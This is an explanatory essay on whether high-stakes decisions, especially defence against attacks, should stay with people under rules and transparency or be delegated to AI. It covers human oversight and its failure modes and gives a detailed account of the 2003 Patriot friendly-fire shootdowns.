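# Rules and transparency or delegation to AI: governing high-stakes decisions, especially defence against attacks

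## The two routes and the case for each

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now contribute to decisions in which an error can kill people, cut off their income or take a hospital's computers offline. For example, software can classify a radar object as hostile for a missile battery or mark a scan as probable cancer for a clinic. Someone has to decide in advance how much of such a decision to leave to the machine and how much to a person, and governments, armies and companies have tried two broad answers.

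In the first route, people make the decision, and rules govern the help they get from AI. The maker must disclose how the system works, the user must explain its outputs, and a person must approve any action before it is taken. In the second route, the AI system decides within limits that people set beforehand, and people judge it by its results. The choice is hardest in defence against attacks, because the attacker determines how much time there is to decide. The crew of an air-defence battery may have seconds, whereas a benefits office can take three weeks over a doubtful claim.

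### Advice, delegation and the loop

AI advice is the output of an AI system (a score, a warning, a recommendation, a target) that a person then uses to make a decision. Delegation means letting an AI system make and carry out a decision, within limits that people set beforehand, without anyone approving the particular case.

A person is in the loop when a system cannot act until she approves the particular action. For example, a bank's fraud software might queue suspicious card payments and block one only when an analyst tells it to. A person is on the loop when the system acts by itself while she watches and can stop it. The bank's software might block payments at once while the analyst watches and can lift any block. People are out of the loop for any single payment if the software blocks payments all night and the bank looks at the error figures on Monday, though people still chose the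 score at which the software blocks and can still switch it off.

The queue is advice and the automatic block is delegation, but a bank can choose an arrangement between them. It might block small payments automatically and queue the large ones, or give the analyst ten minutes to object before a block takes effect. Engin (2025), in *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)*, argues for treating such arrangements as positions on continuous scales. She separates three things that terms like "human in the loop" conflate: who has the authority to decide, how independently the process runs, and who is accountable. For example, two banks can both keep an analyst in the loop but hold different parties accountable for the analyst's mistakes.

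Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would drop the loop metaphor. In robotics, a loop is a real path from sensor to controller to actuator and back. They argue that a loan decision has no such return path, and that the phrase "human in the loop" doesn't specify what the person sees or can change. One of the design questions they list is more useful, namely whether the machine acts unless someone stops it or waits to be told to act. Laws and military directives still use the loop terms, which work if readers take them to describe only that default.

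An arrangement can also shift from advice to delegation without anyone choosing it. The usual cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to flag. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the bias is most likely with a reliable system, because people can then rationally turn their attention to other work. The end result is rubber-stamping, in which a person formally approves a decision they do not or cannot examine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates in-the-loop control as the strongest form of oversight, but also as the slowest and as liable to decay into rubber-stamping when the number of cases rises.

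Human approval can become a rubber stamp even without AI. A May 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a US national security publication, describes Microsoft's "digital escort" programme, which the news organisation ProPublica reported on in 2025. Pentagon rules restricted foreign nationals' access to sensitive systems, so Microsoft hired escorts in the United States to enter code changes for the engineers in China who maintained government cloud systems. The escorts often did not understand the changes, so the arrangement satisfied the rule but checked very little.

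### Who receives the information

Transparency has no effect until information about a system reaches someone who can act on it. The four such recipients are the operator, the person affected, a regulator and the public, and they can act on it in quite different ways.

The operator is the person who decides what to do with the system's output or watches it act. The bank's analyst might see how often the software is wrong about a certain kind of payment. She might also see an explanation of why the system produced a particular output, for example that a payment scored high because the card was used in two countries within an hour. She can use both to reject the output if she has time to read them and her rejection has an effect.

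The cardholder needs less information, and usually needs it later. If the bank tells him that a machine blocked his payment, why it did so, and whom to call, he can contest the decision and supply a fact the software lacked, such as that his daughter was travelling with the second card. But he cannot tell from his own case whether the bank blocks customers from one district twice as often as everyone else. Smith (2025) makes this point about public benefits in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*. She writes that an explanation of why an algorithm refused one claim may satisfy formal transparency and still leave out the data sources, the commercial interests and the biases in the design.

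Patterns of that kind appear only in aggregate, in test results, logs and error rates for different groups. A regulator who receives this data can order a change or forbid the system. Smith adds that such oversight is harder when a public body buys its system from a private vendor, because several organisations each make some of the relevant choices, so it isn't obvious whom to hold accountable, and trade secrecy protects the product from inspection.

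The public can work with much less detail. If people know that the system exists, what it is for and how often it fails, voters can oppose it and customers can leave. But publishing information can also help attackers, a risk that disclosure to a regulator mostly avoids. A bank that publishes the score at which it blocks payments tells fraudsters how to stay under it, and an army faces the same problem with its air defences. If a law requires "transparency" without saying who must receive the information, a bank may comply by sending every cardholder an explanation, even when only a regulator could have found the fault.

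### The case for keeping the decision with people

The argument for rules and transparency rests on four requirements. Someone must answer for the decision, the people it affects must be able to contest it, and errors must be discoverable. Power must also remain subject to checks, so that an agency or a company cannot avoid answering to a court or a parliament by blaming its software. Supporters conclude that the decision should stay with a person who decides on the record, under published rules, because such a person can meet all four requirements.

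Three of the premises support that conclusion less firmly than they seem to. A delegated system can keep logs that auditors can use to find errors, and its logs will probably be better than a tired official's. Courts and parliaments can examine the limits an agency set for its system, as they do its other policies. Whether people can contest a decision depends largely on timing, since the cardholder can appeal after a block but nobody can usefully appeal against a missile strike. The remaining premise is that someone must answer for the decision, and philosophers have argued that delegation undermines this accountability.

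Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people can justly hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. An ordinary machine's behaviour is specified in its operating manual. By switching the machine on, the operator accepts responsibility for whatever it does within the specification, and the manufacturer is responsible if it departs from the specification. But if a machine learns while in use, its rules of action change, and neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict them. Nobody then has enough control to be fairly held responsible, and Matthias calls such cases the responsibility gap.

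One of Matthias's examples is an office lift that learns the building's traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this because the lift had changed its own settings. In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsies, Matthias rejects the obvious remedy of having a person check each output and take responsibility for it. He argues that the software exists for places without an experienced pathologist, and that nobody would need the machine if every machine could have its own expert. This argument overlooks rich hospitals, which can afford both, but it applies uncomfortably well to air defence, where there is little time for a person to check each output.

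Much current software stops learning before its release, but this closes only part of the gap. Matthias also points out that a neural network stores what it has learned in a form nobody can read, so people know the network only by testing it.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to war. He asked who should be held responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would normally count as a war crime, and considered the designers, the commanding officer and the machine. He argued that the more autonomous the weapon is, the less its designers determine what it does, that blaming the officer would hold her responsible for actions she could not control, and that nobody can punish a machine. On his account, a war is just only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it, so he concluded that deploying such weapons would be unethical. Danaher (2017),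 in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls this the classic statement of the argument.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that the military chain of command already provides the responsible people Sparrow could not find. An army distributes responsibility among people at different levels and constrains what each subordinate may do. When a weapon operates inside that system, its creators and superiors can each answer for their own part, whether that is the design, the limits or the order to deploy.

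The reply seems right about foreseeable error. An officer who deploys a weapon knowing that it misidentifies two aircraft in a hundred has accepted that error rate, and she can answer for that decision even though she could not have known which two it would misidentify. The reply is weaker where nobody measured the rate, or where the weapon fails in a way that no test suggested. In those cases, someone in the hierarchy can still be punished, but her position alone does not show that she deserves it.

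Campaigners and diplomats often express the same concern as a demand for meaningful human control. They dispute the details, but the core idea is that people should keep real and informed influence over the use of force. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes two conditions that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed in 2018 and that other fields have since taken up. Tracking requires that the system's behaviour respond to the human's reasons. Tracing requires that one can follow the behaviour back to a person who understood the system and could influence it. Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, and a manager who signs every approval fails tracing if she neither understands the system nor can influence it. Answerability is therefore a reason to have competent people somewhere in the arrangement, but not by itself a reason to have them approve each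 use of force.

### The case for delegation

The case for delegation also has four premises: there is too little time for a review, the system is more accurate than its reviewer, there are more cases than people can attend to, and a rival who delegates gains an advantage. The premises need not all hold at once.

Time is the hardest of these to answer. The essay in The Cipher Brief uses the military model of a decision cycle, in which a force observes, orients, decides and acts. AI can make the first two steps almost instant, but as long as a person decides, the cycle can go no faster than that person. Hiring more reviewers does not help, because ten are no faster than one on a single case. If there is too little time, the reviewer cannot intervene at all. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an override available for only a split second, too briefly for anyone to press the button.

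Volume is a different problem, though people often confuse the two. If a system produces 1,000 alarms a day and each takes five minutes to check properly, the work takes about 83 hours, or more than ten eight-hour shifts. A single analyst working one shift would have 29 seconds per alarm. More staff do help here, and so does sorting the alarms so that people see only the doubtful ones. But a person cannot keep up with software that takes hundreds of small steps to complete one task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action of AI agents (systems that carry out long chains of actions by themselves) and recommends human decisions at chosen points instead.

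The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) offers a rough measure for the premise about accuracy. On GPQA, a test of doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, human experts with PhDs answer about 65% correctly. The strongest GPT-4 baseline scored 39% when the test came out in late 2023, and by 2026 the leading model scored about 94%. Exam questions are not decisions under attack, and the Forum admits that the comparison is imperfect. Still, it poses a problem for anyone who relies on review, because a reviewer who overrules the system whenever she disagrees with it ends up with her own accuracy, which is the lower of the two.

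A reviewer can add something only if she can tell which outputs are wrong. Sometimes she can, because a system's average score does not show where its errors fall, and some of those errors are obvious to a person. Yet Wilson and colleagues surveyed more than a hundred studies and report that combining humans and AI lowered performance where the AI outperformed the humans. A benchmark score cannot show whether a reviewer's errors overlap with the machine's, so the overlap has to be measured in each field.

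The premise about rivals is that an opponent who has removed the human step will act sooner, which does not show that delegated decisions are good ones. It matters where speed decides the contest, as it may when attacking software meets defending software. It does not apply in a hospital, where a disease does not progress faster because doctors decide faster. Both sides can also reason this way, so each may delegate out of fear of the other before either has reason to trust its system. The Cipher Brief essay argues strongly from the threat of rivals, but concedes that the evidence needed to trust most autonomous military capabilities does not yet exist. It limits its argument to a specific class of decisions and states that for most decisions "we want a human making them".

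### Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan's Ford School, surveys policies that require people to oversee official algorithms, 41 of them by Sterz and colleagues' count, and finds that they assume people can do it. Green reads the evidence as showing that people mostly cannot. He also argues that requiring oversight legitimises the system. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm, assign an official to oversee it, and tell critics that a human makes the final decision. When harm follows, the official gets the blame. In 2025 Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers work to a tight schedule and have many cases to get through (Ford School, 2025).

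The essay in The Cipher Brief reaches a similar conclusion in a military context. Human review loses much of its purpose if the reviewer doesn't repeat the machine's work, but repeating it removes much of the reason for using the machine. When the reviewer merely rubber-stamps the machine's output, human approval adds delay without making decisions safer.

Green wants institutions to do the work that policies now assign to the individual overseer. An agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight is effective, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before it starts using the algorithm. Green does not advocate delegation, and for some decisions the right answer may be to use no algorithm.

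The reply is that oversight can be redesigned. According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer needs four things to reduce risk: causal power to change the outcome; epistemic access, meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation and of what would help; self-control, which exhaustion or a very dull job can take away; and intentions that fit the role. Each requirement suggests improvements. Designers can add a way to stop or undo an action. Trainers can confront overseers with deliberate errors so that they learn to spot them. Managers can withhold the machine's output until the reviewer has formed her own view, so that she doesn't anchor on it. They can also review administrative rules, since an overseer who must file a report every time she overrules the system may let doubtful outputs pass.

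One design combines the two routes. The system proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with a probability fixed in advance. The system decides if the set holds a single answer, and a person chooses if it holds several. This raised accuracy on certain tasks.

Other researchers define oversight more broadly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a radiologist who corrects one AI-written report, a developer who notices that the software's performance is drifting and retrains it, and a compliance officer who forces the retraining. Only the radiologist works case by case. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, similarly divides oversight by timing. People can audit what an agent has done, monitor it while it works, or steer it beforehand by setting its task and permissions.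 Developers, auditors and the people who set permissions can all oversee a system that nobody supervises case by case.

The reply answers Green where oversight fails through bad design, such as an overloaded reviewer or a missing stop button. It does not give people more time to decide, and Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that in some settings oversight may not be humanly possible. Green's demand for evidence also still stands. Sterz and colleagues describe the research results as mixed, and Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm, so someone has to measure that reduction.

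### A worked comparison

An invented example shows what people could decide using such measurements. A company's defence software raises 1,000 alarms in a year. Fifty are real attacks and 950 are false alarms, which are harmless events that the software treats as an attack or a fault. For each alarm, the software decides whether to act, for example by cutting a computer off from the network.

Acting alone, the AI stops 95% of the attacks, so it misses 2.5 in an average year. It also acts wrongly on 19 (2%) of the 950 false alarms.

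Now the company has a reviewer approve the software's actions before it takes them. The software still flags 47.5 attacks, but approval comes too late for 40% of them, so another 19 get through and the total missed rises to 21.5. The reviewer also rejects 80% of the 19 wrong actions (the matching number is a coincidence), leaving 3.8. A careless or overloaded reviewer who rejects only 10% leaves 17.1.

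| Arrangement | Missed attacks | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|
| Software acts alone | 2.5 | 19 |
| Reviewer rejects 80% of wrong actions | 21.5 | 3.8 |
| Reviewer rejects 10% of wrong actions | 21.5 | 17.1 |

If a missed attack does harm M and a wrong action does harm W, the total harm is 2.5M + 19W under delegation and 21.5M + 3.8W under careful review. Delegation does less harm when 15.2W < 19M, or when a wrong action is less than 1.25 times as harmful as a missed attack. With the careless reviewer, the condition becomes 1.9W < 19M, so delegation does less harm as long as a wrong action is less than 10 times as harmful as a missed attack. In general, the threshold is the number of attacks missed because of delay divided by the number of wrong actions that the review catches.

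A reviewer's speed matters as much as her care. If approval came too late for only 4% of the flagged attacks, the careful reviewer would miss 1.9 attacks because of delay. The threshold would fall to 0.125, so the company should keep her unless a wrong action does less than an eighth as much harm as a missed attack. An organisation that has not measured how long its reviewers take or how often they catch errors cannot know which side of the threshold it is on.

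If the reviewer is on the loop rather than in it, the software acts at once and she reviews its actions afterwards. The software misses 2.5 attacks. She undoes 80% of its wrong actions, so 15.2 last only until she reaches them and 3.8 remain in place. This may be the best arrangement for cutting a computer off from the network, but it won't work for firing a missile, which can't be undone.

The arithmetic assumes that the reviewer never dismisses a real attack as a false alarm. If she sometimes does, delegation looks better. It also assumes that attackers do not adapt, but an attacker who knows that the software reacts automatically may try to provoke it into disconnecting healthy machines. Finally, it adds up average costs, which makes little sense if a single wrong action could start a war.

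### Four tests

Four tests follow from these arguments, and they apply to any decision that an AI system might advise on or take.

The test of time is whether a review fits between the warning and the harm. The time available should be compared with the time needed to examine the evidence, which can be far longer than the time needed to press a button. If there isn't enough time for that examination, approval will come too late or the reviewer will rubber-stamp the decision, and improving the reviewer's screen will change little.

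The next test is whether the checker could tell a wrong output from a right one with the information she sees, and whether her objection would count. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a reviewer needs usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, and both the authority and the ability to change the outcome; without these, her approval is largely a formality. The World Economic Forum warns that reviewers lose their first-hand command of the work as a system takes over more of it, so a checker who passes this test one year may fail it a few years later.

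A wrong action is reversible if people can largely undo its harm soon after they find the error. Blocking a card payment is usually reversible, but friendly fire, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces that military reports call fratricide, is not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* proposes matching the form of oversight to an action's risk and reversibility, and relaxing approval requirements only as a system demonstrates its reliability. An organisation can therefore delegate the reversible part of a task and keep a person in the loop for the rest. The choice is hard only when an action is irreversible and there is no time to review it, because delay may then be as fatal as error.

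The last test is whether an organisation has settled who answers for errors before anything goes wrong. When AI advises, that is naturally the person who approves the decision, but only if she had the means to refuse. When the decision is delegated to AI, it is whoever set the limits and accepted the known error rate. Naming someone on a form is not enough in either case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an Indian ration shop that relied on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. People went without food they were entitled to, and no identifiable person was effectively responsible for the refusal.

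## Patriot air defence: letting the machine fire

The Patriot is a US Army missile system that entered service in 1984 to shoot down aircraft. The Army later adapted it to intercept ballistic missiles. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the system for more than 35 years, counts it in *Patriot Wars* (2017) among the first American weapons to use lethal force in combat with little direct human oversight. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi missiles, apparently with success every time. They also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

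### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery's radar scans the sky, and its computer combines successive detections of an object into a track, a running record of the object's position and movement. The computer then classifies the track by comparing its speed, altitude and angle of descent with stored criteria. It may label the object an aircraft, a tactical ballistic missile (a short-range missile that flies in an arc towards a ground target) or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery itself. The computer also sends a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. The computer treats a missing answer as one sign that the object is hostile.

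Soldiers in a control van add information the radar cannot supply, such as reports from headquarters, and apply the rules of engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the computer ranks the threats and an operator must authorise each engagement, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, the battery fires at any track that meets the set criteria unless an operator stops the engagement, so the operator is on the loop. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

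Patriot has an automatic mode because ballistic missiles have short flight times. If we ignore air resistance, a missile fired to its maximum range R stays in the air for √(2R/g) seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. That gives just under three minutes for a range of 150 km and just under six for 600 km. A crew has only part of this time, because the radar must first detect the missile and the interceptor must then fly out to meet it. Hawley writes that such an engagement is too complex and too short for people to take part in directly, and that a saturation attack, in which many missiles arrive together, could overwhelm a crew that stayed in the loop.

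### How automatic fire became the default

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the automatic firing logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace shared with friendly aircraft, where misclassification is much more likely. Hawley calls its algorithms brittle in this airspace, meaning they can't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. The studies he worked on before 1984 argued against using automatic mode against aircraft, and in its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use it.

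That changed with the Gulf War of 1991, when crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army considered the results a triumph. The military and the manufacturer, Raytheon, claimed a success rate of up to 80%, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but congressional auditors later put it at no more than four Scuds out of 47. Crews also reported near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of trouble if the Army kept using automatic mode without preparing for it, but says it had no effect. The Army instead cut the training and experience of its crews. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites official guidance from 2002 that made automatic engagement the default.

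### The Tornado and the F-16

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The Patriot battery's screen had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, describes several checks that failed together.

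The classification criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so they were broad enough to fit a jet starting its descent. The inquiry thought they should have covered only the threat known to exist in Iraq. The Tornado's encrypted IFF did not respond, probably because its power supply had failed without the cockpit instruments showing it. Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted IFF codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and had little idea of what else was flying nearby.

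The crew had about one minute to decide according to the British account, but less than ten seconds according to Hawley (2007) in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from the classification to the destruction of the aircraft at three minutes. These figures may measure different intervals. A short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the inquiry found that the computer would have reclassified the track as the flight path changed. But the US Army had trained its crews to engage early and trust the system. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the campaign, concluded that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules of engagement.

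The loss of the Tornado therefore seems to have resulted more from the system's bad advice than from delegating the decision to fire. According to the British summary, the crew chose to launch. Kahn and colleagues likewise note that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person approved firing on a misidentified track.

On 24 March, another battery locked its radar on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The battery was preparing to fire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. The F-16's pilot fired first, and AP reported that the anti-radiation missile damaged the battery's radar but caused no known American casualties. The pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy missile site, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Warned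 by a machine and short of time, the pilot made much the same kind of mistake as the crew that shot down the Tornado.

### The F/A-18 and the second look

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted people to check again before any launch. Batteries left the computer in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, while this arrangement was in force, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

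The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of the shootdown. One battery reported the jet to its command centre as an Iraqi missile, and the centre entered it as a missile track. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front also detected a missile and concluded that it and the unit it was defending were targets. Each report made the operators at all three posts more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two interceptors.

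Hawley disputes that last step. In his account, the tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know the batteries were in that mode or forgot it under pressure. The investigation's wording, as NBC News quotes it, is compatible with Hawley's version. It describes an order to bring the battery "to launch status" and says that soldiers violated the procedures for doing so.

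Hawley also explains that the target was a false track caused by electromagnetic interference, and that no Iraqi missile existed. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. The seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18. Central Command's summary did not explain the misidentification, but CBS-11 News (2004), whose reporter had travelled with a Patriot battery, found evidence that other friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles.

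The standby rule formally moved people from on the loop to in the loop, but in practice it gave them a switch that released the launcher for whatever target the computer had selected. A person who approves an engagement has to know that she is approving it, and the tactical director apparently did not. The agreement between the three posts was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because they relied on the same type of equipment and reported to one another, so an error at one could mislead the others.

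An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Two engagements out of eleven

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley calls this 18% rate of friendly fire unacceptable. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claims that Patriot destroyed all nine Iraqi missiles. The Defense Science Board counts eight successes that other sensors confirmed and one probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. According to Arms Control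 Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Patriot units let another six Iraqi missiles pass because of where they were going to land.

The 18% figure is the share of Patriot's engagements that were friendly fire, not the chance that Patriot takes an aircraft for a missile. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every missile engaged, and the Board estimates that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Suppose there were two million such observations and one in a million led to a mistaken engagement. Patriot's classifier would be extremely accurate, but the system would still have shot down two aircraft. With only nine real missiles to engage, those errors would make up two of 11 engagements, or 18%. In a raid of 200 missiles, the same two errors would be about 1% of engagements.

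Two errors are also too few to establish a rate. If the 11 engagements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share of friendly fire would run from about 2% to 52%. They were not fully independent, because the crews shared software, training and an unreliable IFF system.

The record is even less informative about whether automatic mode was necessary. Neither the Board's summary nor the Army's statement divides the nine successes by mode, so nobody can use them to work out how many missiles would have got through if a person had approved each shot. The cost comparison in the previous section needs that number. The Board notes that the Iraqi missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight. But their short range made interception harder, as did the coalition's aim of hitting them at high altitude in case they carried chemical warheads.

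The Board judged the missile defence a substantial success but recommended more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support it. Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but it was poorly suited to 30 days with nine missile engagements and thousands of friendly flights.

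Its other two criticisms concern the information a battery receives. The encrypted IFF system "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. Patriot, radar aircraft and warships also lacked the links to share what they saw, though planners tended to assume the links existed, and a battery could be "very much alone". These faults matter whether the crew or the computer decides to fire. The British inquiry found that a working encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the Tornado from being misclassified as a missile, so neither would have had a reason to engage it.

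### Why supervising is harder than operating

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who then headed the Army's air defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who led the resulting study, begins his explanation with how automation changes the job.

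Someone who operates a system by hand deals with each track, so she already knows the situation when something odd appears. A supervisor has less to do at any moment but more indicators to watch. People are bad at watching for rare events, and a long run of correct outputs encourages automation bias. When a fault appears, the supervisor notices it late, has to work out what is happening before she can intervene, and may be out of practice at operating the system by hand.

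Improving the machine can make the remaining human job harder, because faults become rarer and tend to be the unusual cases. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) calls this a catch-22. Designers automate a task because they think a machine can do it better than a person, then leave a person to spot the machine's mistakes.

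The laboratory found that Patriot's developers had automated functions without examining whether crews could do the work left to them. It called this "undisciplined automation". Operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks, but operator training never covered the problem. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever its official mode.

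A legal requirement for "positive human control", similar to the Pentagon's later directive on autonomous weapons, made little difference. In Hawley's experience, officials considered the requirement met if there was a "warm body" at the console. Hawley and colleagues propose a stricter test, under which the decision whether to shoot must come from conscious problem solving rather than uncritical acceptance of the system's recommendation.

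Hawley is not a neutral witness, since the 2003 losses confirmed his own 1992 warning. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised training that taught crews to trust the system, and the Army's board of inquiry objected to the training's reliance on "rote drills".

### Training and its limits

Hawley wants crews to develop the expertise to think critically about an unfolding situation, using a deep knowledge of tactics and of the system. Crews should practise on difficult cases and get feedback from people who are good at the job. They should learn how the classification works and when it fails, so that they trust it in some situations and question it in others. The Defense Science Board similarly wanted confusing scenarios that included events nobody had briefed the crew about.

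The Army rarely gives Patriot operators enough time to develop expertise. Hawley writes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that operators need several years of full-time work to become even competent journeymen, but the personnel system keeps moving them to other posts. His team ran a demonstration course built on deliberate practice, with positive results. Units could then buy the training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part.

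Later tests suggest that the problem persisted. Hawley reported that friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test of upgraded Patriot software. In 2017 he reported that such incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He had also become less confident in his own remedy, writing that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for this work and that it may be unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. Better training should reduce errors, but there is no combat record from which to estimate by how much.

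Immediately after the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force withdrew Patriot's authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* adds that commanders barred crews from setting launchers to fully automatic. Getting permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile allows, so in Hawley's view the Air Force had in effect removed Patriot from combat. No more Iraqi missiles came, so nobody found out how much harm the restriction would have done.

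A later modification, Weapon Safe, replaced the improvised use of standby. When it is on, operators must explicitly consent before the system engages a track. This might well have saved the F/A-18, because the tactical director had not meant to fire, but it would not have saved the Tornado if, as the British account indicates, the Patriot crew chose to engage.

### The Navy's Aegis

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis, the radar and missile system on many US Navy warships. The two offer similar degrees of automation.

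| What the crew does | Patriot mode | Aegis mode |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies each track and decides whether to fire | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Decides whether to fire at tracks that the computer has identified | Automatic identification | IFF, identification and drop-track rules |
| Fires by hand at threats that the computer has picked out | Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM |
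| Can halt an engagement that the computer has started | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special |

The services use these modes differently. The Army made automatic engagement its default and put two soldiers in a van in charge of engagements. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even in an autonomous mode. The Navy can also activate its three identification rules separately. One sends IFF queries automatically within a chosen area, and another removes probable clutter from the display. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot is that its automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points where an operator can influence the engagement.

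Navy training also encourages more scepticism. A 1991 manual warns that the IFF equipment may be faulty and tells crews to send as many air units as possible to the unidentified contact. But if time is short and no correct reply arrives, it requires them to assume the contact is an enemy, so a Tornado with a dead transponder might have been shot down under that rule too.

In the Navy's best-known error, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, during the Iran–Iraq War, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. Kahn and colleagues report that Aegis worked correctly and identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft and the ship fired.

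Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of harm from bias against automation. It isn't clear that the crew distrusted the machine, though, since by the same account they did not seem to recognise what it was indicating. Whatever the cause, people had largely correct data and made the wrong decision. An automatic rule to fire only on descending or military aircraft might have spared the airliner, depending on the parameters the crew would have set. One Navy disaster and two Army ones are also too few to establish an error rate for either service.

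More recent losses add little to the comparison so far. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that both pilots ejected safely and that US Central Command acknowledged an investigation into what it called an apparent case of friendly fire. The Gettysburg is also an Aegis ship, so its crew could have fired by hand or let the computer fire, and we can't tell from the shootdown alone which they did. In March 2026, three US F-15Es were lost over Kuwait. According to press accounts of a preliminary inquiry, a Kuwaiti pilot was responsible. If that is right, the losses are not evidence about automated air defence.

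### Limits that depend on the machine's own labels

According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in 2003. It was supposed to engage only ballistic missiles and, in self-defence, anti-radiation missiles. It still destroyed both aircraft under these limits, because its computer determined which objects counted as missiles. A limit that depends on the system's own classifications gives no protection when the system misclassifies an object.

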